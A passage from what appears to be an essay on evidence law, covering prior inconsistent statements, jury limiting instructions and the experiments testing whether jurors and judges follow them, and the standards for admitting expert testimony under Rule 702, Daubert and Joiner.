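Defendants can also benefit when earlier statements count as proof, even though they have nothing to prove. In *United States v. McGirt* (2023), a man was on trial for sexually abusing a child. It was his second trial, because the first court had lacked jurisdiction. At the first trial the child's grandmother, who was then in a relationship with him, gave testimony that tended to help him. By the second trial the relationship had ended and her account had changed. The judge told the jury to use her earlier testimony only to assess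 credibility. But she had given it under oath, and even the narrow rule allowed it as proof.

The federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit overturned the conviction. If the jury had been allowed to use the earlier testimony as proof of the facts, it could have found that the child's mother had invented the accusation and that McGirt and the child were rarely alone together. Those findings would have undermined other prosecution witnesses as well as the grandmother, which an attack on her credibility alone could not do.

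The law professor Colin Miller objected in his public comment that a court could now convict someone solely on a statement that the witness herself rejects. Capra considered such a case in his memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. A man tells a friend that he saw the defendant set fire to a warehouse, then testifies that he and the defendant were bowling that night, and no other evidence points to the defendant. Capra thought a conviction would be unlikely to survive review, but that it could. His main answer to the objection was that the rules of evidence govern admissibility, while a separate test governs whether the evidence is sufficient to convict. He added that a conviction based only on a dying declaration would be more troubling, since nobody can cross-examine the person who made it.

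The answer is correct, but it leaves much to the judge who applies the separate test. In the warehouse case, the only person who claims to know has told the jury under oath that the accusation is false. Even if the accusation were as reliable as the bystander's first statement, a 79% probability could be enough for a civil verdict but should not be enough for a conviction. The committee considered requiring corroboration but dropped the idea in 2024, and the Justice Department was among those who opposed it. Louisiana does require corroboration in criminal cases.

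The other critical comment came from a law firm worried about deepfakes, meaning convincing fake recordings made with AI. Capra replied that people can fake any kind of recorded evidence, so the risk was no reason to single out inconsistent statements.

A recording requirement would have been easier to defend. Connecticut has one, and several other states accept a recording or a signed document in place of an oath. Michael Graham, whose article had reviewed the original rule, supported the amendment partly because telephones and police body cameras now record most of the statements that lawyers offer. If he is right, a recording requirement would exclude few statements, and those would be the ones whose existence and wording are most open to dispute. The committee answered that an unrecorded statement is no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact. But a recording can also show whether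 the officer suggested the answer, for example by asking, "It was red, wasn't it?"

### England, Canada and Australia

England abandoned the older rule for criminal cases more than twenty years before the American federal courts did. Under section 119 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement is evidence of what it asserts if she admits making it or a party proves that she did. When a parliamentary committee debated the clause, the opposition spokesman Dominic Grieve said it gave him "quite serious concern", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 103* (2003). He pointed out that witnesses very often depart from what they told the police.

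Section 119 is broader than the American amendment in that it also covers absent witnesses. In an example from the official notes, a woman's statement that she saw a man outside a jeweller's on Monday is admitted as hearsay. If she had earlier said that she did not see him on Monday, that statement can be used as evidence that she didn't. The argument that the witness is in court to answer questions can't justify this, because she is absent.

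English law's main safeguard is section 125, which requires the judge to stop a jury trial at the end of the prosecution's case if that case depends on an out-of-court statement so unconvincing that a conviction would be unsafe. This does not prevent every conviction of the kind Miller feared. In *R v Joyce and Joyce* (2005), the Court of Appeal upheld shooting convictions that depended on the earlier statements of three eyewitnesses who had withdrawn their identifications at trial.

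The Supreme Court of Canada faced the problem of the red car in *R. v. B. (K.G.)* (1993), a homicide case. Three youths told police in separate videotaped interviews that their friend had admitted to a stabbing. At trial they said they had lied in the interviews. The trial judge had no doubt that these retractions were false, but under the older rule he could use the interviews only as a reason to disbelieve the youths. He didn't have enough other evidence to identify the killer, so he acquitted the friend.

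The Supreme Court ordered a new trial and replaced the rule. A Canadian judge may now admit an inconsistent statement as proof if it is reliable enough. The Court said a statement would normally qualify if the witness made it under oath after a warning about the penalties for lying, the police videotaped all of it, and the other side can cross-examine the witness at trial. Other guarantees of reliability can replace the oath and the video. This approach meets the objections to the older rule most directly, since the factfinder can watch the witness make the first statement and hear the questions that led to it. But it excludes many casual remarks that may be true.

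Australia's federal Evidence Act 1995 goes furthest in allowing such statements as proof. Under section 60, once a court admits a statement for some purpose other than its truth, the hearsay rule no longer prevents the court from using it to prove the facts it asserts. The section does not apply to evidence of an admission in a criminal case. Besides a witness's prior inconsistent statements, it can cover what other people told an expert who relies on it for an opinion, which is close to the use that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Smith v. Arizona*. Australian judges can restrict a particular use under section 136 if it might be unfairly prejudicial or misleading, whereas American judges traditionally started from the limited use.

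### When the separation protects something else

In *Harris v. New York* (1971), an undercover officer testified that Harris had sold him heroin twice. Harris denied the first sale and said the bag in the second contained baking powder. He had told the police something different after his arrest, but they had not given him all the warnings that *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires before they question a suspect in custody. The prosecution could not use those statements to prove its case, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that it could use them to impeach him. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that *Miranda* did not give defendants "a license to use perjury by way of a defense".

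Harris did not claim the police had forced him to speak, and the Court allowed the impeachment only if the statements were trustworthy. If accuracy were all that mattered, the jury should have used them as proof. The law bars their use as proof of guilt to protect the privilege against self-incrimination and to give the police a reason to issue the warnings. The majority thought losing the statements as proof would deter the police enough. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the police would still gain by breaking the rules, because a defendant who had talked would now be afraid to testify.

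The 2026 amendment does not change this. A defendant's own words were never hearsay when the prosecution offered them, so the hearsay rule did not stop them from being used to prove guilt. The committee's reasons don't apply here either. If jurors can't keep the two uses apart, that is a reason to let them treat the bystander's "red" as proof of the colour, but in *Harris* it is a reason to keep the statement from them altogether, because jurors who ignore the instruction give the police the benefit that the law means to deny them. Similarly, a developer might forbid an AI evaluator to use an author's private medical history, and evidence that the history made its scores more accurate would not be a reason to lift the ban.

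In *James v. Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Harris* to defence witnesses other than the defendant. After an unlawful arrest, a murder suspect told detectives that his hair had been reddish-brown on the day of the shooting and that he had since changed it. Eyewitnesses had described a gunman with reddish hair. A family friend then testified for the defence that his hair had been black that day. The suspect's statement would have shown that her testimony was false or mistaken, but the Court barred the prosecution from using it. The Court reasoned that a wider exception would make unlawful arrests more useful to the police and discourage defendants from calling honest witnesses.

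## Jury instructions and whether jurors can follow them

In *James*, the Court kept the suspect's statement from the jury altogether. More often, a judge lets jurors hear the evidence and tells them how to use it. Judges give four kinds of instruction. General guidance tells jurors what to consider when judging any witness, and a caution warns them about a kind of witness who is risky to rely on. A limiting instruction lets them use evidence for one purpose but not another. An instruction to disregard tells them to ignore something they already heard.

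### What judges tell juries

Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for criminal trials, which is typical of general guidance, jurors may believe "everything a witness says, or part of it, or none of it". The instruction then lists much the same factors as Justice Martin did in *Kruk*, without weighting them.

American judges often caution jurors to take special care with the testimony of an accomplice or a paid informant, who may lie to please the prosecution. In *R v Turnbull* (1977), England's Court of Appeal required a caution about eyewitnesses who may be honest but mistaken. If the prosecution's case depends wholly or largely on an identification that the defence says is mistaken, the judge must warn the jury of the special need for caution and explain why. The judge should mention that "a mistaken witness can be a convincing one" and that several witnesses can all be mistaken.

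The judge must also direct the jurors to consider how long the witness saw the person, from how far away and in what light, and whether anything blocked the view. Jurors must also consider whether the witness had seen the person before, and how much time passed before the witness identified the person to the police. Even if the witness claims to have recognised someone familiar, the judge should remind jurors that people sometimes make mistakes in recognising close relatives and friends. If the sighting was poor and no other evidence supports the identification, the judge must stop the case.

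If the guard has no grudge against Ellis and is obviously sincere, jurors may not consider whether the guard is mistaken. The *Turnbull* warning directs them to f, the chance that the guard would name Ellis if the figure was somebody else. Sincerity does little to reduce that chance. But the warning makes verdicts more accurate only if jurors lower their trust more for a glimpse in a dark corridor than for a long look in good light. If it made them distrust all eyewitnesses equally, it would prevent some correct convictions as well as wrong ones.

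Jurors do seem to respond to some cautions. Law professor David Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) cites a 1980 experiment in which mock jurors gave less weight to lie-detector evidence after a judge warned them that the tests were only 80% accurate.

Rule 105 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs limiting instructions. If evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, or against one party but not another, the judge must restrict its use and instruct the jury accordingly if a party asks in time. Earlier examples include the accomplice's confession in *Street* and Ellis's old burglary conviction. The 2026 amendment on inconsistent statements removes the need for one common limiting instruction, but many others remain.

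A judge gives an instruction to disregard when the jury has heard something it should not have heard for any purpose. For example, a witness blurts out that Ellis has been in prison, Ellis's lawyer objects, and the judge tells the jurors to ignore the remark. The judge could instead declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury, but judges seldom do this because it is expensive.

Appeal courts presume that jurors follow these instructions. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, an article for trial lawyers, calls Rule 105 the most powerful of the evidence rules because a judge who relies on this presumption can admit almost anything. But courts do not apply the presumption consistently. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describe the case of John Poole, whom a Michigan court sentenced to life in prison when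 he was eighteen. His lawyer had not objected when the jury heard an inadmissible statement in which Poole's uncle implicated him. A court later excused the lawyer, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the presumption that such an instruction works when a lawyer requests it.

### *Shepard* and *Bruton*

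In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), the government accused an army doctor of poisoning his wife. She had told her nurse, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me." The trial judge admitted this as a dying declaration, but the Supreme Court held that it did not qualify because she still hoped to recover when she said it.

The government then argued that the wife's words answered the defence's suggestion of suicide, because they tended to show that she did not want to die, even if she was wrong about who had poisoned her. Justice Benjamin Cardozo rejected the argument, partly because the prosecution had not offered the words for that purpose at the trial. He also thought that no jury could have used them only for that purpose. "Discrimination so subtle is a feat beyond the compass of ordinary minds," he wrote, and the "reverberating clang" of the accusation would drown out everything else. His objection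 is psychological. The two uses are logically distinct, but jurors would find the accusation so much more interesting that they would hardly notice the permitted use.

Other judges were blunter about limiting instructions. Learned Hand said they required a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew it was "unmitigated fiction" to assume they work. Courts nevertheless kept relying on them for decades.

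*Bruton v. United States* (1968) made an exception. The government tried George Bruton and William Evans together for armed postal robbery. A postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed to committing the robbery with Bruton. The confession was admissible against Evans as his own words, but it was hearsay against Bruton. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The judge told the jury to consider the confession only against Evans, and the jury convicted both men.

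The Supreme Court overturned Bruton's conviction and overruled a decision from eleven years earlier that had allowed such instructions. Justice Brennan wrote that in some contexts the risk that jurors will not or cannot follow an instruction is so great, and the consequences for the defendant so serious, that "the practical and human limitations of the jury system cannot be ignored". In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the Court had likewise refused to trust jurors to ignore a confession they found involuntary.

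Justice White, dissenting in *Bruton*, pointed out that people often disregard alleged facts when they have good reason to doubt the source. He thought jurors would find an accomplice's accusation easier to disregard than a defendant's own confession, since the accomplice may hope to shift the blame. Brennan thought the same motive was a reason to keep the accusation out, because it made cross-examination even more necessary. Both points are reasonable. Jurors who distrust Evans, the accomplice, may well discount what he said about Bruton, but they could still give it some weight, and Bruton had no chance to show them how much to discount it.

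### Redaction and separate trials

If prosecutors can't rely on an instruction, they can try the defendants separately, so that the jury that decides Bruton's case never hears Evans's confession. This protects Bruton completely, but witnesses have to testify twice, the two juries may reach inconsistent verdicts, and the defendant whose trial comes second gets a preview of the evidence. Some courts instead use two juries in one courtroom and send one out while the other hears the confession. Prosecutors can also choose not to use the confession.

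The easier option is redaction, or editing the confession before the jury hears it. Suppose Ellis and a colleague, Nolan, stand trial together, and Nolan has told the police, "Ellis and I took the money." If the jury hears only "I took the money", nothing in the confession refers to Ellis. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a confession from which the prosecution had removed every reference to the other defendant's existence, even though other evidence linked her to the events it described. The judge still had to instruct the jury not to use the confession against her.

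In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), the Court held that replacing a name with a blank or the word "deleted" did not satisfy *Bruton*. A jury that hears "Deleted and I took the money" will look at the other man in the dock. But in *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Court allowed a federal agent to testify that one defendant had described "the other person" shooting a woman in a van. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that jurors could easily work out who the other person was. Her objection is persuasive as a matter of psychology, because a juror who sees two men on trial for one killing, and hears that one of them described what "the other person" did, can easily tell who is meant.

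Redaction can also distort the evidence against the person who confessed. If Nolan said, "Ellis planned it and I only kept watch," cutting the part about Ellis also removes Nolan's claim that someone else planned the crime.

Lawyers have also proposed redacting other evidence that jurors may misuse despite instructions. The Temple Law School article draws on a brief about a recorded interrogation in which a detective tells the suspect, "I know that you were right there." The usual remedy is to tell jurors that those words only explain how the police questioned the suspect. The brief argued for cutting them from the recording. Similarly, a developer can either tell an AI evaluator to ignore a source label or remove the label.

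### Experiments on jurors

In a typical experiment, mock jurors read, hear or watch an invented trial in which the judge excludes a piece of evidence, and then give a verdict. Researchers can compare them with mock jurors who were never given the evidence, or who were given it without any instruction. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and a small but robust effect remained after the judge told jurors to ignore it. The remaining effect was larger when the judge gave no reason for excluding incriminating evidence, or said that the police had obtained it illegally. It was smaller when the judge said that the evidence was unreliable, was hearsay or had no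 bearing on the case.

In an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997), mock jurors learned of a wiretap recording that incriminated the defendant, and the judge told them to disregard it. They followed this instruction when the judge said the recording was unreliable, but less consistently when the judge said the police had obtained it illegally.

The jurors who heard that the recording was unreliable may have given it little weight for that reason rather than because the judge told them to. A juror who learns that the police broke the law to get a clear recording still has good evidence of guilt, so following the instruction means knowingly reaching a less accurate verdict. Instructions are therefore probably least effective where the law restricts evidence to protect something other than accuracy, as in *Harris*.

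Explaining why jurors should disregard evidence does not always help them do so. In experiments by Kerri Pickel (1995), mock jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge explained the law, but they disregarded a previous conviction only when the judge gave no explanation. An explanation may help only if jurors find it convincing.

Some evidence is also harder to ignore than other evidence. In two experiments by Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was neutral, but if it was unusual, they favoured conviction more than jurors who had not heard it. This fits Cardozo's worry about the "reverberating clang". An instruction to disregard evidence can even make jurors give it more weight. In a study from the 1950s, mock jurors awarded more damages when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when they heard about the insurance without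 any objection. Psychologists have suggested that people resent being told what they may not consider, or that trying to suppress a thought keeps bringing it back.

Experiments have given more mixed results than lawyers tend to assume on whether jurors can put aside previous convictions, the standard example of evidence that they supposedly can't. In several experiments, mock jurors used a conviction as evidence of guilt after a judge had told them to use it only to assess credibility. But researchers at the London School of Economics reported in 1973 that a conviction raised the rate of guilty verdicts only if it was for a similar offence, and that an instruction to disregard it eliminated the effect.

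In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) set out to find better ways of counteracting the effect of a criminal record, but had trouble finding such an effect. They gave 1,432 Americans an online account of a theft case, which in some versions also included an arson charge. They varied whether a co-worker or a police officer revealed the defendant's past, how closely the earlier crime resembled the new one, and whether he had been convicted or only suspected of it. None of these variations significantly raised the rate of guilty verdicts, though evidence from an unauthorised wiretap easily did.

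The researchers then tried several ways to reduce the wiretap's effect. Besides a plain instruction to ignore the evidence, they tried acknowledging how hard this is and explaining why it matters for a fair trial. They also offered some participants a bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had not come across the evidence. No court could offer such a bonus, but it gives participants a strong reason to imagine the case without the wiretap. These measures reduced the wiretap's effect but did not eliminate it.

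Sandberg and colleagues tested four ways to help jurors disregard evidence. In their invented case, a man claims that he shot someone in self-defence during a bar fight, and the jury hears about an old conviction that the judge then excludes. In the first method, the defence lawyer raises suspicion by asking why the prosecution mentioned the conviction and suggesting that its case must be weak. In the second, the judge gives a substantive reason for the exclusion, which is that old convictions are less relevant than new ones. The other two methods come at the start of the trial, when jurors either commit to disregarding inadmissible evidence or advise future jurors on how to do so.

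The first study assigned 322 people to the sixteen possible combinations of these aids. Only the combination of all four had a statistically significant effect: 60% of verdicts were not guilty with all four aids, compared with 48% with none. But the researchers tested fifteen effects without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the aids had any effect, at least one of fifteen independent tests would look significant about 54% of the time.

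The second study compared four groups totaling 624 people. The defendant was found guilty by 43.5% of those who never heard about the conviction, 44.7% of those who heard about it without objection, 46.5% of those whom the judge told to disregard it, and 37.2% of those who got the instruction and all four aids. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly. The difference between the plain instruction and the instruction with aids was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.049). On the usual two-tailed test, p was 0.098. The paper says that people who received only the plain instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their conviction rate was 1.25 times as high.

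A more basic problem is that the conviction itself had no detectable effect, so the study can't show that an instruction failed to remove an effect or that the aids removed one. The group with all four aids convicted less often than the group that had never heard of the conviction, which suggests that the aids, if they did anything, favoured the defendant in some other way. An obvious reason is that the suspicion aid consists of a lawyer arguing that the prosecution's case is weak.

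### Experiments on judges

Judges who sit without a jury often rule on whether evidence is admissible and then decide the case themselves. Courts generally presume that judges can ignore what they have excluded. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this on 265 American judges at judicial education conferences. The judges read short cases and ruled on them. For each case, some saw only the admissible evidence, while others also saw information they were not supposed to use. In most cases, the second group first had to rule on whether they could use it.

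The table compares judges who did not see the information with judges who saw it and either excluded it themselves or knew they could not use it. For the search, it compares judges deciding whether to issue a warrant with judges who already knew what the police had found.

| Information | Ruling | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
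| Claimant's settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Private talk with a lawyer that undermines the claim | Found for claimant | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Claimant's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
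| Drugs and a gun found in a search | Found probable cause | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The information influenced the judges in five of the seven kinds of case, though for the old fraud convictions the difference was only marginally significant. Some of the other effects were very large. In the contract case, judges listened to a tape in which the claimant admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the film credit he was now suing over. Judges who ruled that the tape was privileged, and so could not count, were still about half as likely to find for him as judges who knew nothing of it. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case.

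The results hold even if judges who exclude evidence differ from other judges in ways that affect their verdicts. If we include the judges who admitted the evidence, 27.8% of those who heard the tape found for the claimant, and 16.7% of those who read about the complainant's sexual history convicted. Both are still far below the rates for judges who did not have the information.

The search and the confession are harder to interpret. A Northwestern University study of jurors, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), found that they awarded punitive damages against the police for an illegal search 52% of the time if the search had turned up wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time if it had not or if they did not know the outcome. The judges answered a different question and may have relied on a rule of thumb, such as not accepting an officer's word that a car smelled of drugs.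 Respect for constitutional rights might explain both results, but respect for the lawyer's privilege did not keep judges from being influenced in the contract case.

The judges may also have been influenced a little. If knowing the outcome of the search had changed the rate of rulings by twenty percentage points, the experiment would have had only about a 57% chance of detecting the change, and for the confession the chance was 67%. These results make an effect as large as the one in the sexual assault case unlikely, but they do not show that judges can ignore a confession completely.

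### Do instructions work well enough?

Sklansky thinks jury instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. He rejects the common view that they obviously fail but that the legal system has to pretend otherwise. Critics often miss this. For example, the brief in the Temple Law School article quotes his summary of that view, including the line that instructions "do not work", as if he agreed with it.

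Sklansky distinguishes forgetting evidence from disregarding it. Jurors can't forget a confession on command, but a judge asks them only to leave it out of their reasons. All legal reasoning requires people to base decisions on some facts and not others. Many psychologists think that jurors fit the evidence into a story, which makes it hard to remove one piece afterwards. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so they may also be able to revise them when a judge tells them to disregard some of it.

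He also examined 33 published studies and found that jurors sometimes followed instructions, sometimes ignored them and sometimes did the opposite. Many of the studies were poorly designed to test whether an instruction helps. Suppose 40% of mock jurors convict without a piece of evidence, 60% convict with it, and 45% convict when they hear it but the judge tells them to disregard it. The instruction has removed three-quarters of the evidence's effect. But comparing only the 45% with the 40% can suggest that jurors failed to disregard the evidence, and some studies made only that comparison. Others used instructions that made little sense, or treated the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that an instruction had no effect.

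Most studies also left out deliberation. Jurors who discuss a case sometimes remind one another not to use excluded evidence, and the studies that included deliberation were more likely to find that instructions worked. In a 1994 experiment, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared wholly effective for mock jurors who deliberated but only partly effective for those who didn't. The instruction changed the deliberating jurors' verdicts without changing their private beliefs about guilt. This is a good result legally, because jurors should acquit a defendant they privately believe is guilty if the admissible evidence doesn't prove it.

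The meta-analysis supports Sklansky's claim that instructions work imperfectly. An effect remained despite them, but it was small on average and varied with what the judge said. The wiretap results in Engel and colleagues are also consistent with the claim, since the interventions reduced the effect without removing it. Sandberg and colleagues' second study is not evidence against the claim, because there was no detectable effect for the instruction to reduce.

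The experiments on judges are more of a problem for him, but they have the design flaw he identified. They compare judges who excluded the information with judges who never saw it, so they show that exclusion doesn't fully remove the information's influence, not that exclusion does nothing. We can instead compare the judges who excluded the evidence with those who admitted it. In the contract case, 29.2% of the judges who excluded the tape found for the claimant, against 25% of those who admitted it. In the sexual assault case, 20% of those who excluded the history convicted, against 7.7% of those who admitted it. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if exclusion helped a little, but neither is statistically significant. Only twelve or thirteen judges admitted the evidence in each case, and they may have thought the evidence more important to begin with.

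Sklansky's case is weaker on whether instructions work *well enough*. He argues that they need only keep errors small compared with the other imperfections of a jury trial. That is a sensible standard for a stray remark about insurance. But a small average effect can include many jurors whom the evidence does not influence and a few whose verdict it changes. In a criminal trial, if the conviction rate were still five percentage points too high after an instruction, one defendant in twenty would be convicted because of evidence the jury was told to ignore. An average over many kinds of evidence is also a poor guide to the worst kinds, such as a co-defendant's confession, which is far more powerful than most of what judges tell jurors to ignore.

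Sklansky accepts that courts should sometimes refuse to rely on an instruction, so *Bruton* is compatible with his position. He denies that the jury system would collapse if courts did this more often. Judges apply most rules of evidence by keeping evidence from the jury, which makes an instruction unnecessary. If inadmissible evidence reaches the jury anyway, the mistake is usually too minor to justify a new trial. He wants courts to find out where instructions fail instead of assuming that they all work or that none do.

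Mock-jury studies can only partly answer that question. Participants know that nobody will go to prison. In Sandberg and colleagues' second study, participants spent an average of about eight minutes on the case, and the researchers did not check whether they were paying attention. Researchers usually design close cases, which make an effect easier to see but may exaggerate how often inadmissible evidence changes real verdicts. Sklansky notes that mock and real jurors seem to reason in broadly similar ways, so using volunteers is probably a smaller problem than the lack of deliberation. He also suspects that psychologists were more willing to publish results that embarrassed the law. This is plausible, but he has no measure of how much it distorts the published research.

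Evidence from real juries is scarce. Researchers who watched recorded deliberations from fifty civil trials in Arizona expected to see jurors struggling with limiting instructions, but few of the trials had any, and those instructions rarely concerned anything important. Instructions about insurance seemed only partly effective, and jurors often speculated about insurance even in trials where nobody had mentioned it.

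## Expert and machine evidence: testing the method instead of the person

The jury normally decides how reliable an ordinary witness is. But expert witnesses can give opinions about events they never saw, and jurors often know too little about the subject to tell a good opinion from a bad one. A federal judge therefore examines how an expert reached an opinion before the jury hears it.

### What Rule 702 requires

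Suppose the police find a partial shoeprint on the storeroom floor, and the prosecution wants an examiner to testify that Ellis's shoe left it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the examiner to have suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The rule's other requirements, (a) to (d), concern the testimony.

Under (a), the examiner's specialised knowledge must help the factfinder understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. It probably would here, because few jurors know how much two worn soles of the same model differ. Under (b), the testimony must be based on sufficient facts or data, and a smudge an inch wide may not be enough. Under (c), it must be the product of reliable principles and methods, so the prosecution needs some proof that examiners can match prints to shoes. Under (d), the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods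 to the facts of the case. An examiner can fail (d) by skipping a step, or by following every step and then testifying that no other shoe could have left the print when the method can't support that claim.

A 2023 amendment reworded (d) to discourage overstatement of this kind. It also wrote the standard of proof into the rule, so the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four requirements. Furman explained that many courts and litigants had been treating those requirements as questions of weight. The neighbour who heard a quarrel through a thick wall may testify even if the judge doubts that she understood it. But if the judge isn't persuaded that the examiner's method works, the jury should not hear the examiner's opinion, however honest the examiner is.

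The judge does not have to find the opinion correct. Two experts who disagree can both satisfy Rule 702, and the jury then decides between them.

### *Daubert* and *Joiner*

The modern approach comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects in humans. The children's eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure, and unpublished recalculations of the published human data. The lower courts rejected this evidence under a test from 1923, which required a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field.

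The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules had replaced that test. Justice Harry Blackmun told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control how people apply it. General acceptance still counts, but no single factor is decisive. The judge's focus must be "solely on principles and methodology", not on the conclusions they generate. Blackmun expected lawyers to challenge shaky but admissible opinions through cross-examination and opposing evidence.

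*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) showed how hard it is to examine a method without looking at the conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer in his thirties. He blamed PCBs, chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. They also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers had declined to conclude that PCBs caused the lung cancer deaths they found. In another, the increase in deaths was not statistically significant. A third concerned workers exposed to mineral oil and didn't mention PCBs. The people in the fourth had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens.

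The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". Experts normally extrapolate from existing data, but a judge may find too large a gap between the data and the opinion. Courts need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in part, objected that Joiner's experts had relied on all the studies together. Scientists often do this, and a judge who rejects weak studies one at a time can overlook their combined strength. Five independent studies with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, although five with a ratio of 1 still combine to 1. Stevens's objection therefore applies when a judge demands that each study prove the case, but not when the studies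 concern a different chemical.

*Joiner* is easier to reconcile with *Daubert* if a judge treats a surprising conclusion as a reason to look for a bad step in the reasoning. An improbable claim can make its source less likely to be reliable, as with the guard who named Ellis. A judge who finds no bad step should still admit the opinion, because otherwise the judge is deciding the case in place of the jury.

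### Error rates and validation

Validation means testing a method on cases where the testers already know the right answer. As with the guard, judging a method that matches faces, prints or DNA requires h, the chance that it reports a match when there is one, and f, the chance that it reports a match when there isn't. A single "error rate" can hide a high f. If 95% of the pairs in a test are true matches, a program that always reports a match is wrong only 5% of the time, even though its f is 100%.

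Suppose a face-recognition program compares an image from the storeroom camera with Ellis's staff photograph. In tests on well-lit images, h was 0.99 and f was 0.001, for a likelihood ratio of 990. In tests on dim images, h was 0.8 and f was 0.05, for a ratio of 16. If the chance that it was Ellis was 1% before the comparison, a match raises it to 91% using the well-lit figures but only to 14% using the dim ones. A party that quotes the well-lit figures for a dim image misleads the court, even though the figures are accurate.

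Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. A program that makes no false matches in 300 attempts could still have a false-match rate of 1%, since a program with that rate would produce the same result about 5% of the time.

Courts admitted some forensic methods for decades before anyone tested them properly. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed studies of fingerprint examiners and concluded that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. The council also distinguished whether a method works in general from whether an examiner applied it properly in a particular case, which roughly correspond to requirements (c) and (d). A low average error rate is evidence only that the method works in general.

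### What moves mock jurors

Once the judge admits an expert, jurors may respond to the method, the explanation or the person. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three experiments on this with 1,853 American adults recruited online. Participants read about a murder trial, based on a real case, in which a highway patrol officer was accused of killing a student. They read summaries of eleven witnesses' testimony, then a transcript in which a DNA expert testified that DNA from the victim's car door handle was the officer's. A guilty verdict therefore agreed with the expert.

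The researchers randomly varied whether the expert had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. In the first two experiments, they also varied whether the expert had handled the evidence or only supervised the laboratory, and the first included a hired expert who had only reviewed the report. In the second and third, they varied the expert's gender. Participants gave a verdict and rated the expert, including how satisfying they found the explanation, from 1 to 7.

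The third experiment also varied the explanation. Both versions had the same conclusion and the same basis for it, but in one the expert was less confident and less clear, and kept saying "like".

The table shows how each factor changed the odds of a guilty verdict. A figure of 1 means no change.

| Factor | Study 1 (464 people) | Study 2 (651) | Study 3 (738) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate instead of bachelor's degree | 1.41, not significant | 0.87, not significant | Not significant |
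| Contact with the evidence | 1.34 for each step closer | Not significant | Not varied |
| Expert's gender | Not varied | Not significant | Not significant |
| Clearer explanation | Not varied | Not varied | Not significant |
| Each extra point of satisfaction | 1.88 | 1.53 | 1.44 |

Participants rated experts with doctorates as more expert in all three studies, but this didn't lead to significantly more guilty verdicts. Gittings and colleagues concluded that satisfaction with the explanation, not the expert's personal characteristics, reliably predicted verdicts.

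Ratings of the explanation did predict verdicts, but this doesn't show that good explanations cause guilty verdicts. Participants gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation, so those who had already decided that the officer was guilty may have rated it more highly as a result. Only the third study could test causation directly, and in that study the clearer explanation had no significant overall effect on verdicts. It did raise ratings of the expert's expertise, and higher ratings were associated with more guilty verdicts, but the researchers did not randomly assign those ratings, so the association may not be causal. They pointed out that participants found the two versions almost equally satisfying (6.06 against 5.67), so a bigger difference might have changed verdicts.

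The researchers varied how the expert spoke, not whether the DNA method was sound. Because a fluent expert can explain a bad method, even a clear effect would not have shown that jurors judge methods well. The researchers also cited research finding that both jurors and judges have trouble telling sound science from flawed science. That finding supports screening experts before they reach a jury, but it also suggests that judges will make mistakes when screening them.

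### Why the hearsay rule does not cover machines

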